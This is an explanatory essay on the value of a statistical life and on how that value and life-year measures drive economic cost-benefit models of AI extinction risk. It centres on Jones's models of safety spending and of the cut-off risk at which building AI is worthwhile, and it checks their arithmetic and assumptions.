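# Valuing lives and life-years saved by AI in cost-benefit models of AI risk

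## How economists put a value on a life saved

Cost-benefit models of AI risk weigh the possible gains from advanced artificial intelligence, mostly higher incomes and longer lives, against the chance that it kills everyone. They usually produce a cut-off risk, the highest one-time probability of extinction at which going ahead with AI is still worthwhile in the model. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has built several such models. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), he looks back on a surprising result from his earlier work, that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI lowers death rates.

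That result depends heavily on longer life, so it matters a lot how the model values a life, or a year of life, against everything else people want. Economists developed methods for this long before anyone applied them to AI. Governments had to compare deaths prevented with dollars spent to judge whether a guard rail or a smokestack filter was worth its cost.

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, and each would pay $1,000 to eliminate that risk. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, though nobody can say whose. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. It equals what a person will pay for a small cut in the risk of death, divided by the size of the cut: $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10,000,000.

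### Wages, surveys and small risks

Most estimates come from the labor market. If employers have to pay extra to fill dangerous jobs, the extra pay shows how much workers want in return for the risk. Economists compare wages and fatal accidents across occupations and industries, using statistics to adjust for other influences on pay, such as education and experience. If workers who run an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year earn $1,000 more than otherwise similar workers, the VSL is again $10 million. The same reasoning applies to purchases that reduce risk, such as smoke detectors and safer cars. The method's great strength is that it relies on choices involving real money. But it assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. *As the VSL Turns*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, criticizes the wage studies for tending to look only at blue-collar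 jobs held mostly by men.

In surveys, researchers describe a small reduction in the risk of death and ask people how much they would pay for it. Surveys can cover risks that wage data cannot, such as cancer from polluted air or the risks that children and retired people face. But respondents don't actually pay, and very small probabilities are hard to think about. For example, someone might offer $100 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk and the same $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk. Those answers imply VSLs of $1 million and $10 million.

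In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the VSL for people under 18 at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and went back to one VSL for all ages. The Commission explained in the Federal Register (2026) that the doubling rested on only four survey studies, two of them from outside the United States. The studies dealt with deaths from illness, not from faulty products, and some of the differences between child and adult values were not statistically significant.

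Many studies estimate the VSL, but their results differ widely. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) cites a 2025 OECD review that compared 277 studies covering 49 countries. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists the 26 estimates behind its own VSL in *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024), and they range from $1.3 million to $30.2 million in 2022 dollars. Twenty-one are based on wages and five on surveys. EPA acknowledges that the wage estimates may contain considerable measurement error.

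A VSL, however it is estimated, is a price for small risks, not for the life of a known person. EPA stresses this in its question-and-answer page, *Mortality Risk Valuation*, and adds that its rules typically change a person's risk of death by no more than 1 in 1,000 per year. The agency once wanted to replace the term with dollars per "micro-risk", a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million is $10 per micro-risk, which sounds much less like the price of a particular person's life.

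The restriction to small risks also has a practical reason. A person who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk will not pay $5 million to remove a 1-in-2 risk, because hardly anyone has that much money. There may also be no sum large enough to compensate the person for taking a 1-in-2 risk. The dollar amount is proportional to the risk only when the risk is close to zero. Models of AI risk often use extinction probabilities of 1 percent, 10 percent or more, which are far larger than the risks that the wage studies measured.

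### Life-years, health, time and curvature

The value of a statistical life-year, or VSLY, is the money value of one more year of life. Analysts seldom measure it directly. They usually divide a VSL by the remaining years of life it is assumed to cover, giving later years less weight.

A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is one year of life multiplied by a health weight, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 come to 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health.

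The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year it is delayed. At 3 percent, a benefit 40 years away counts for about 31 percent as much as the same benefit today, and at 7 percent it counts for less than 7 percent as much. One reason to discount is that people expect to be richer later, so a dollar will matter less to them then. Another is pure time preference, which means giving less weight to a benefit only because it comes later.

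Utility is economists' measure of how well off someone is. The curvature of utility, written gamma, measures how fast extra consumption loses value as a person consumes more. If gamma is 0, each extra dollar of consumption adds the same utility. Jones assumes a gamma of 2, which means that doubling a person's consumption cuts the utility of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. Some models apply the same idea to years of life, so that the hundredth year adds less utility than the fiftieth.

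### What US agencies use in 2026

The Department of Transportation (DOT) currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 dollars, according to the version of its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) effective from March 20, 2026. The value was $9.1 million in 2012. DOT has kept the method it adopted in 2013, and the whole increase since then comes from rising prices and real incomes.

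The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gets almost the same number using its own method. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central VSL of $14.1 million for deaths prevented in 2026, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million. HHS began with a literature review that put the midpoint at $9.0 million in 2013, then adjusted for inflation and for growth in real earnings. For future years it assumes that a 1 percent rise in income raises the VSL by 1 percent.

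HHS also publishes a value per life-year, which it calculates by dividing the VSL by the discounted life expectancy of a 40-year-old. A 40-year-old can expect another 40.7 years, which discount to 23.1 years at a 3 percent rate and 13.7 years at 7 percent. A life-year is therefore worth $611,000 at 3 percent and $1.03 million at 7 percent. The higher rate gives a higher value because the same VSL is divided by fewer years. At the 3 percent rate, HHS values a QALY at $726,000, more than a life-year, because a 40-year-old has fewer QALYs left than years. EPA does not recommend the life-year method, saying that it rests on large assumptions, some of which empirical studies have contradicted.

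EPA's central VSL estimate is $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, with a standard deviation of $7.2 million, which is lower than DOT's $12.5 million for the same year. It is also much older, drawing on 26 estimates that all date from 1974 to 1991. EPA says these estimates "may rely on obsolete preferences for risk and income". The agency sent its scientific advisers a white paper on new methods in 2010 and received their review in 2011, but its public page, last updated in January 2026, still describes new guidance as under development.

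The $10 million used in Jones's paper is a round, slightly dated figure. It is below the central values of all three agencies, though well within the HHS range. Any estimate that is simply a risk multiplied by a VSL would be 41 percent higher with the HHS central value.

Federal agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions for cost-benefit analysis. OMB rewrote the 2003 circular in November 2023. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the changes included replacing the discount rates of 3 and 7 percent with a single rate of 2 percent. President Trump later issued an executive order directing OMB to revoke the new circular. OMB did so in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. HHS was still using the 2003 version in March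 2026, so it gives its life-year values at both 3 and 7 percent.

In January 2026 several news outlets reported that EPA would stop putting a dollar value on lives saved by cleaner air. The reports are correct, but some of the headlines left out the limits of the change. The new policy first appeared in EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a final rule on gas turbines at power plants. In it, EPA announced that it "is no longer monetizing benefits" (as quoted by Hubbell and Krupnick) from reducing two pollutants, ozone and fine particles (under 2.5 micrometers across, often called soot). EPA would still count tons of emissions, but it would not price their effects until it had enough confidence in the modeling. An internal email reported in The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution*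 (2026) extended the policy to every proposal from EPA's air office.

EPA denies that it now ignores deaths. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that not monetizing an effect "DOES NOT equal not considering" it. The agency's VSL remains the default in its guidelines. EPA questions how well anyone can model the harm from these two pollutants, and says past analyses gave the public false precision.

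Hubbell, who used to lead EPA's team on such estimates, and Krupnick find this unconvincing. They reply that EPA has published ranges and probability distributions for these benefits for decades, and that outside scientific panels have repeatedly approved the methods. They also note that the turbine analysis has only six lines on uncertainty about costs, yet still reports the costs in dollars. They seem clearly right on this point, since uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a wide range. Leaving the benefit out of the dollar totals counts it as zero. That omission is large for these pollutants, because fewer deaths from fine particles and ozone have supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped to bring the VSL into government, called a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented" in comments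 published by Newsday.

The practice continues outside the agency. In November 2026, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the air-quality and health cost of repealing federal standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

### How a value of life gets into a model of AI risk

A modeler can use the VSL in dollars, as a regulator would, and Jones opens his 2025 paper this way. If a life is worth $10 million, then avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth 1 percent of that, or $100,000 for each person, which is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Anyone can check the calculation or change the VSL. But this method treats a 1 percent risk of death as small, even though it is ten times the top of EPA's usual range.

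A more elaborate approach puts the value of life inside a utility function. In Jones's model a person who consumes an amount *c* in a year gets utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

where γ is the curvature and being dead counts as zero. The constant ū stands for what being alive is worth apart from the amount consumed. Economists cannot observe it, so they work backward from the VSL. Ten million dollars is roughly 180 times what an average American consumed in 2023 ($56,000), and Jones calibrates his model so that a person's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. The VSL enters at that one point only. From then on the model generates its own value of life, which goes up as people get richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them while being alive to spend it matters as much as ever. With a gamma of 2 the second term is simply −1/c, so no amount of consumption can lift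 a year's utility above ū. Another year of life, by contrast, adds a whole new u(c).

Modelers can also leave money out and count expected years of life. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without AI, and would have 80 with it if they survive its arrival. With a probability of extinction *p*, they can expect (1 − p) × 80 years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below 50 percent. The calculation involves no VSL, incomes or exchange rates, so a farmer in Malawi counts as much as a banker in Zurich. It still involves value judgments, because the eightieth year counts as much as the first unless the modeler adds discounting, health weights or a nonlinear value for additional years. It also gives no weight to any effect AI might have on people's incomes.

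## Pricing extinction risk with the value of a statistical life

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it less likely to kill everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. People wouldn't have to pay that all at once, because it buys protection for the rest of their lives, perhaps 40 years or more. Jones spreads the sum over the 10 or 20 years in which the risk might materialize, which gives roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year. This is the maximum people would pay for a program certain to eliminate the risk.

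Jones supports the calculation with a comparison to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the US population. The country lost nearly 4 percent of GDP as people cut back on economic activity. If Americans gave up that much over Covid, spending a similar amount to reduce AI risk looks reasonable. Jones admits that the comparison is loose. The 0.3 percent died despite the precautions, so the figure doesn't show how much risk the lost output removed, and nobody had decided that 4 percent was the right amount to give up. The VSL implies a much larger amount, since 0.3 percent of $10 million is $30,000 per person, or about 35 percent of annual GDP per capita. An earlier model by Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a death rate of 0.44 percent and put the willingness to pay at 28 percent of GDP.

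### The spending formula and its results

A willingness to pay for safety doesn't settle how much to spend, because the money may not buy much safety. Jones therefore looks for the level of spending at which one more dollar costs people as much utility today as it adds to their expected future. If *s* is the share of GDP spent, that level satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

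Effectiveness is the percentage by which the extinction risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low value. With a risk of 1 percent and a value of life of 180 years of consumption, the product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so *s* is also about 1.8 percent. This estimate is no more reliable than the effectiveness figure, which is a guess.

The full model lets effectiveness vary with spending. It starts from a 1 percent risk, half of which spending cannot remove. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, bringing the risk down to 0.75 percent. On these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years in both the January and March 2025 versions of the paper. It is 8.3 percent with a VSL of $5 million and 20.2 percent with $15 million. The $14.1 million that HHS uses would give 19.5 percent. Halving the risk has the same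 effect as halving the VSL, because the model multiplies the two.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from 0 to 2 percent, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the other inputs from similarly wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, usually because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

These percentages look too high, even on Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 a person, and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that cut of a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000 a person.

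The problem seems to be the units. A period in the model lasts ten years, and the spending share applies to all ten, but the model sets the value of life at 180 times one year's consumption. A $10 million value of life is 18 times ten years' consumption. With a ratio of 18, optimal spending is zero if the risk is 1 percent, 8.3 percent of GDP if it is 5 percent, and 15.8 percent of GDP if it is 10 percent. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The case for very heavy spending therefore holds for someone who accepts those estimates, but not at the 1 percent risk in Jones's baseline.

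Jones also makes a more modest claim that doesn't depend on the units. Slides from August 2025 conclude that spending about $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. That is roughly $294 for each of 340 million Americans. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending pays for itself if it lowers extinction risk by 0.003 percentage points.

All of these figures price only the lives that AI might end. The lives it might save barely enter the analysis, though Jones mentions longer lives as a reason to try a VSL as high as $15 million. Leaving out the lives saved makes sense if the money goes to safety research. But if the precaution is to slow AI down, some people will die waiting for cures that AI would have brought sooner, and the model has no term for that part of the cost. Jones's 2024 paper does weigh longer lives against extinction.

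### From small risks to large ones

The VSL is a price for risks of around 1 in 10,000, and Jones's utility function makes it possible to check how far that price can stretch. Set a person's current consumption at 1 and gamma at 2. In the US calibration a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so v = 6. (This matches a life worth 180 years of consumption if the remaining years, after discounting, count as 30.) The utility function is then

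u(c) = 7 − 1/c

which equals 6 at today's consumption and can never rise above 7.

A one-time risk of death *d* lowers expected utility from 6 to 6(1 − d). Giving up a share *s* of consumption for ever lowers it to 7 − 1/(1 − s). The most a person would give up to avoid the risk is the share that makes these two equal:

s = 6d / (1 + 6d)

The number of years the person has left multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. A similar calculation shows that a permanent raise in consumption of 6d / (1 − 7d) would persuade the same person to *accept* the risk.

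| One-time risk of death | Straight multiplication (6 × d) | Share of consumption given up for ever to avoid it | Permanent raise needed to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 6% | 5.7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | 46% |
| 10% | 60% | 37.5% | 200% |
| 50% | 300% | 75% | no raise is enough |

Multiplying the VSL by the risk is accurate enough at a 1 percent risk, where it overstates what people would pay by 6 percent. That error is tiny compared with the disagreement over the VSL itself. The overstatement grows to 60 percent at a 10 percent risk. At a 50 percent risk, the result is four times too high and is more money than anyone has.

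When people are deciding whether to take a gamble, multiplying the risk by the VSL errs in the opposite direction, greatly understating the benefits they would need to accept a large risk. Someone who would give up 37.5 percent of consumption to escape a 10 percent risk would want consumption to triple before accepting the same risk. Above a risk of one in seven, or about 14 percent, no amount of consumption is enough, because utility can't exceed 7. This matters for cut-off risks, since going ahead with AI means accepting a risk in return for benefits.

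The function becomes doubtful at the extremes. It implies that a person would give up at most 86 percent of consumption to avoid certain death. That would leave about $8,000 a year at US levels, so the function implies that living on less is worse than death, yet billions of people live on less and do not wish to die.

In *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, Ian Martin of the London School of Economics and Robert Pindyck of MIT also use a permanent share, defining willingness to pay as the largest fraction of consumption that society would give up, now and throughout the future, to avert a catastrophe. Most earlier work on catastrophes had counted only lost consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2019) converts mass deaths into an equally bad drop in consumption. Using VSL estimates, it finds that avoiding major pandemics is worth 10 percent or more of annual consumption,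 partly because society also faces a risk of deep economic contractions. The risk of pandemics also raises what people would pay to make their consumption safer.

They also examine how the value of averting one catastrophe depends on the others, which means that a government can't price each threat separately and add up the results. Under Jones's function, for example, avoiding one 10 percent risk of death is worth 37.5 percent of consumption, so two such risks priced separately come to 75 percent. Together they amount to a 19 percent risk, and avoiding both is worth only 53 percent.

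### Results that don't start from a VSL

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives much more extreme estimates. It models a planner who acts for everyone and can pay to replace a risky AI with a perfectly safe one. In the main example, a safe AI would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year. The planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption a year to avoid even a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction 50 years later.

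These results assume a gamma of 1, which the two economists consider low. At higher values, they report, the planner would either refuse to build AI or give up almost everything to make it safe. With their preferred gamma of 1.5, the planner goes ahead only if the one-time risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. (One sentence in the paper misprints this as 0.0028 percent.)

Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of subsistence rather than calibrating their model to a VSL. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a gamma of 1, that ratio makes a year of life worth nearly 11 years' consumption, not quite twice Jones's figure. Avoiding a 10 percent risk would then be worth 66 percent of consumption even without growth, and the prospect of 30 percent growth raises that to 87.5 percent.

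With a gamma of 1.5, a year of life in Growiec and Prettner's model is worth about 430 years' consumption. At US consumption levels that is about $24 million, more than any federal agency's VSL for an entire life. If a year of life is instead worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's calibration, and Growiec and Prettner's gamma, discount rate and growth rates are kept, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. They describe their results as robust to a wide variety of parameter choices, and they did vary gamma, growth and the discount rate. But their very low tolerance for risk depends heavily on a value of life that they never checked against the evidence.

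### Extinction and the sum of individual deaths

Wage studies measure how much extra pay workers require to risk their own lives when everyone else would survive. Applying the result to extinction assumes that the death of everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Lashkari (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether this assumption is right in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*.

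Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examines government spending on another threat to the whole species, asteroids. She estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defense, and guesses that this halved a 2.4-in-a-million yearly risk to the US population. Over ten years, the spending comes to about $0.75 million per American life saved, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million figure for a life ten years from now.

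Her estimate is rough because it treats an asteroid that could destroy one American city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilization raises the implied value to about $1.2 million, which is still very low. Chevalier suggests that people may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths. But she also points out that the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge, and that each country can leave others to pay, since deflecting an asteroid protects everyone. Confusion and free-riding seem the likelier causes, because the public does not appear indifferent to the risk. In a 2023 Pew survey that she cites, 60 percent of Americans wanted asteroid defense to be NASA's highest priority.

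Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner argue in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) that people who care about their children can partly hedge against their own deaths, because the children live on. Extinction removes that hedge. If so, a price based on individual risks is too low.

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, stresses in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that people rebuild after a war or a depression, whereas extinction ends all future consumption and wellbeing. He uses Jones's results to argue that heavy spending is justified even for someone who gives future generations no weight, though he presents the 8 percent simulation average as Jones's baseline. He adds that on a person-affecting view, which counts only people who already exist, the loss is limited to them, while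 on the total view it includes every worthwhile life that would have followed.

The VSL can't measure that further loss, since future people don't participate in today's labor market. Jones makes a small allowance for it in one variant by adding a future generation as large as the present population and valuing each of its members' lives at twice the remaining life of an average American. This triples the value at stake and raises spending in the published model from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

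### Cheaper ways to buy years of life

One objection is that life-years can be saved elsewhere for much less money. HHS values a QALY at $726,000, but health systems in rich countries typically consider it reasonable to pay up to about $100,000 for one. Some charities in poor countries save a life for around $5,000. It seems odd to spend on the scale of $10 million per life on uncertain protection against AI when so many lives could be saved for less.

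At the 3 percent discount rate, the HHS figures imply that a 40-year-old has about 19 QALYs left, worth $1.9 million at the health-system price of $100,000 each. In Jones's published model, optimal spending falls to zero once the VSL drops below about $2.4 million, so using the health-system price would reduce it from 15.8 percent to zero.

The reply is that the two prices measure different things. A health system has a fixed budget, and its threshold reflects what it must give up elsewhere to fund a new treatment. The VSL measures how much of their own consumption people would trade for safety. If treatments costing $150,000 per QALY go unfunded while people would pay $700,000, the health budget may simply be too small. The objection is strong, though, when money for AI safety would otherwise go to hospitals or malaria nets, because the money should then go first to wherever it costs least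 to save a life, whatever the VSL.

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more government spending on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. Their approach only requires governments to be consistent, valuing the prevention of a death from AI as much as the prevention of a death on the road. They prefer it to the longtermist argument, which relies on the enormous number of people who may live in the future. That argument would have governments reduce the risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, and Shulman and Thornley think a democracy can't act on it.

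Its conclusion also holds at a lower VSL. Reducing extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $3.4 trillion to 340 million Americans at $10 million a life, and about $650 billion at the health-system price of $1.9 million.

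## Trading growth and longer lives against extinction

Jones's spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks whether anyone should. He supposes that AI would raise economic growth to 10 percent a year if all goes well, but carries some chance of killing everyone, and he asks how large that chance could be before a planner acting for the whole of society should refuse to build it.

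The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), contains two models. In the first, the planner chooses how long to run the AI. In the second, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it, and AI may lengthen lives as well as raise incomes.

### From $10 million to six years of consumption

Jones starts with a 40-year-old American whose life is worth $10 million and who might live for 40 more years. Dividing one by the other gives $250,000 for each year of life. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth 6.25 years' consumption, which Jones rounds to 6. This ratio is v. (HHS would discount the 40 years before dividing, which raises v, while the $56,000 consumption figure in Jones's 2025 paper would lower it to about 4.5.)

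Within the model, v is the utility of a year of life divided by the value of that year's consumption, with every dollar priced at what one more dollar would add:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = ū × c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. Jones measures consumption in units of today's US average, so c starts at 1 and the formula simplifies to v = ū − 1/(γ−1). Setting v to 6 gives ū = 7 if γ is 2 and ū = 6.5 if γ is 3.

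With a gamma of 2, this gives the same utility function as before, 7 − 1/c, so even unlimited wealth would raise utility by only one unit from today's 6. Doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13.

### How long to run the AI

In the first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the added risk, which holds until v reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Population size and the discount rate scale the gain and the expected loss equally, so neither affects the answer.

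With log utility (a gamma of 1), v rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the accumulated chance of extinction is 33 percent. With a gamma of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57 percent and the accumulated risk is 4 percent. A gamma of 3 roughly halves these numbers.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the planner should stop when v reaches 5. But v is already 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, even with log utility. Raising the assumed risk from 1 percent to 2 percent therefore reduces the optimal time running the AI from forty years to zero, and Jones calls both risk values "completely made up". The second model avoids this problem by solving for the risk instead of assuming it.

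People would also disagree about when to stop the AI. Someone with half the average US consumption has a v of only 2.5 if gamma is 2, and would want the AI to run for about 11 years. Jones infers that poor people would accept bigger gambles than rich people would. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from SIEPR, his institute at Stanford, he adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

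### The planner's choice

The second model puts all of the extinction risk at the start. If humanity survives, consumption grows at the new rate for ever, and people may die at a lower rate too. The planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date and discounts the future. For each person alive today, welfare comes to

W = ū / (r + m) − 1 / [(γ−1) × (r + m + (γ−1)g)]

where *m* is the mortality rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption and *r* is an effective discount rate, which Jones sets at 1 percent. It equals the planner's time preference minus the birth rate, because births enlarge the future population and so work against discounting.

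With a probability of extinction *p*, and with death counting as zero, going ahead is worth (1 − p) times welfare with AI. The planner goes ahead if that exceeds welfare without AI. The cut-off risk is therefore

p* = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI)

With a gamma of 2 and the matching ū of 7, the welfare formula becomes

W = 7 / (1% + m) − 1 / (1% + m + g)

The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had unlimited consumption. The second is the shortfall from that ceiling, and it shrinks as growth speeds up.

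Without AI, Jones assumes that 1 percent of people die each year, which means an average life of 100 years, and that consumption grows by 2 percent a year. The first term is 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350 and the shortfall is 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, so welfare is 325. (The unit is a year of today's average consumption, which makes 325 about $13 million.)

Growth of 10 percent cuts the shortfall to 1 ÷ 0.12 = 8.3 and raises welfare to 341.7. The planner can have welfare of 325 for certain, or 341.7 with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of extinction. Since 325 is 95.1 percent of 341.7, the gamble is worth taking only if p is below 4.9 percent.

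If AI also halves the mortality rate, to 0.5 percent, the first term rises to 7 ÷ 0.015 = 466.7, welfare to 458, and the cut-off to 29.0 percent.

| Gamma of 2 | Ceiling | Shortfall | Welfare | Cut-off risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 350 | 25 | 325 | – |
| AI raises growth to 10% | 350 | 8.3 | 341.7 | 4.9% |
| AI halves mortality, growth stays at 2% | 466.7 | 28.6 | 438.1 | 25.8% |
| AI does both | 466.7 | 8.7 | 458 | 29.0% |

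Halving mortality gives a cut-off of 25.8 percent even without additional growth. Jones doesn't report this case, but it follows from the same formula. Little of the 29 percent cut-off therefore depends on AI raising incomes.

### Results for different curvatures

Jones repeats the calculation for three values of gamma. He also tries the most extreme growth possible, a "singularity" that immediately gives everyone infinite consumption. In the table, the column for halved mortality alone again comes from applying his formula, and the other four columns are his.

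| Gamma | 10% growth | Halved mortality alone | 10% growth and halved mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 28.3% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The value of growth depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function. Near log utility, a planner would accept a 35 percent risk of extinction for 10 percent growth, and a 93 percent risk for infinite consumption. If gamma, the curvature parameter, is 1 or less, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one reason to prefer a higher gamma.

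With a gamma of 2 or 3, infinite consumption is barely better than 10 percent growth. In the worked case, the shortfall without AI is 25, so no amount of wealth could add more than 25 to the 325 that people have anyway.

That conclusion depends on the ceiling, ū, staying where it is. Tom Houlden's forum post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), which extends Jones's paper, passes on an objection from the economist Philip Trammell. Someone with infinite wealth today can't buy medicines or devices that nobody has invented, so an infinitely rich person a thousand years from now could live better. New products would then raise ū. If AI raised ū from 7 to 8 and growth to 10 percent, without changing mortality, the cut-off with a gamma of 2 would be 17 percent instead of 4.9 percent. The objection is a good one, because ū is based on what Americans will pay for safety today, which is very weak evidence of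 how good life could become.

Curvature hardly matters for longer lives. The cut-off for halved mortality alone stays between 25 and 29 percent in all three rows.

### Why longer lives count for so much

Jones's explanation is that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extinction takes away years of life and lower mortality adds them, so the two can be compared without using the utility of consumption. A summary of his Princeton lecture (Markus' Academy, 2023) describes the change as trading lives against lives instead of lives against consumption. In his slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025), Jones writes that each person "dies from cancer or dies from A.I." and that only the total risk matters.

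The arithmetic is simple if consumption stays constant. Welfare is then the utility of one year divided by r + m, and the utility of a year cancels when the planner compares the two futures. Halving mortality lowers r + m from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, so the cut-off is 1 − 1.5/2 = 25 percent. The VSL doesn't appear in this calculation, and neither does gamma. What remains is the mortality rates and the discount rate. (With a much lower discount rate, Jones gets cut-offs above 90 percent.)

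So the VSL, which strongly affects the results of the spending model, matters here mainly through its effect on the value of growth. Halving v to 3 raises the growth-only cut-off from 4.9 to 8.7 percent, a large proportional increase, but raises the cut-off for growth with halved mortality only from 29.0 to 32.2 percent.

Health gains matter even if mortality falls by much less than half. With a gamma of 2, lowering the mortality rate by a tenth, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, is worth slightly more than raising growth from 2 to 10 percent forever. Lowering it by 14 percent is worth slightly more than infinite consumption. An analyst who considers a 200-year life expectancy unrealistic could still find that health gains make up most of the case for going ahead.

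This also limits a conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner find that a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, and they state that only unbounded utility could overturn this. Their claim may hold when the benefit is faster growth, which is the case they consider. But the utility function in Jones's bottom row is also bounded, and halving mortality still raises the cut-off from 1.9 to 26.5 percent. Growiec and Prettner's very high value of life wouldn't prevent this increase, since the value of life cancels out of the mortality calculation.

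### Longer lives or more people

Births and deaths enter the formula only through the difference between them, which is the growth rate of the population. If AI raised the birth rate by half a percentage point and left mortality unchanged, nobody would live longer, but welfare would rise by exactly as much as if mortality fell by half a point. The 29 percent cut-off would also be the same.

This happens because the planner adds up the utility of everyone alive at each date, without distinguishing between a year lived by an existing person and a year lived by a new one. Someone who cares about longer lives for existing people but is indifferent to a larger population should check this version of the result before accepting it.

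Houlden derives a similar result for the first model. Population growth of 0.5 percent a year while the AI runs cancels half of a 1 percent yearly extinction risk. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, the planner never has a reason to stop the AI.

In the LessWrong post *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024) replaces births and deaths with a single rate of population growth and lets AI double it from 1 to 2 percent. Together with infinite consumption, this gives a cut-off for acceptable extinction risk of 52 percent, compared with 30 percent in Jones's original. Faster population growth would justify still larger risks, up to near-certain extinction, which harsimony treats as a defect.

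One proposed fix makes welfare depend on the logarithm of population, which lowers the cut-off to 36 percent. That figure is unreliable because harsimony sets today's population at 1 to simplify the algebra. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive today contribute nothing at the start. Adding a constant to a utility function usually doesn't matter, but here it changes the comparison with extinction, whose value is fixed at zero.

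A second fix, in which the value of additional people falls even faster, gives 8 percent. Faster population growth then adds almost nothing to welfare at today's population, so the result is close to the 7.1 percent that Jones gives for infinite consumption alone.

Jones later changed the welfare function. According to Houlden's summary, the revised version adds up lifetime utilities. Individuals discount the later years of their own lives at one rate, and the planner discounts later generations at another. The function therefore counts a longer life as a benefit to the person who lives it, separate from any increase in births.

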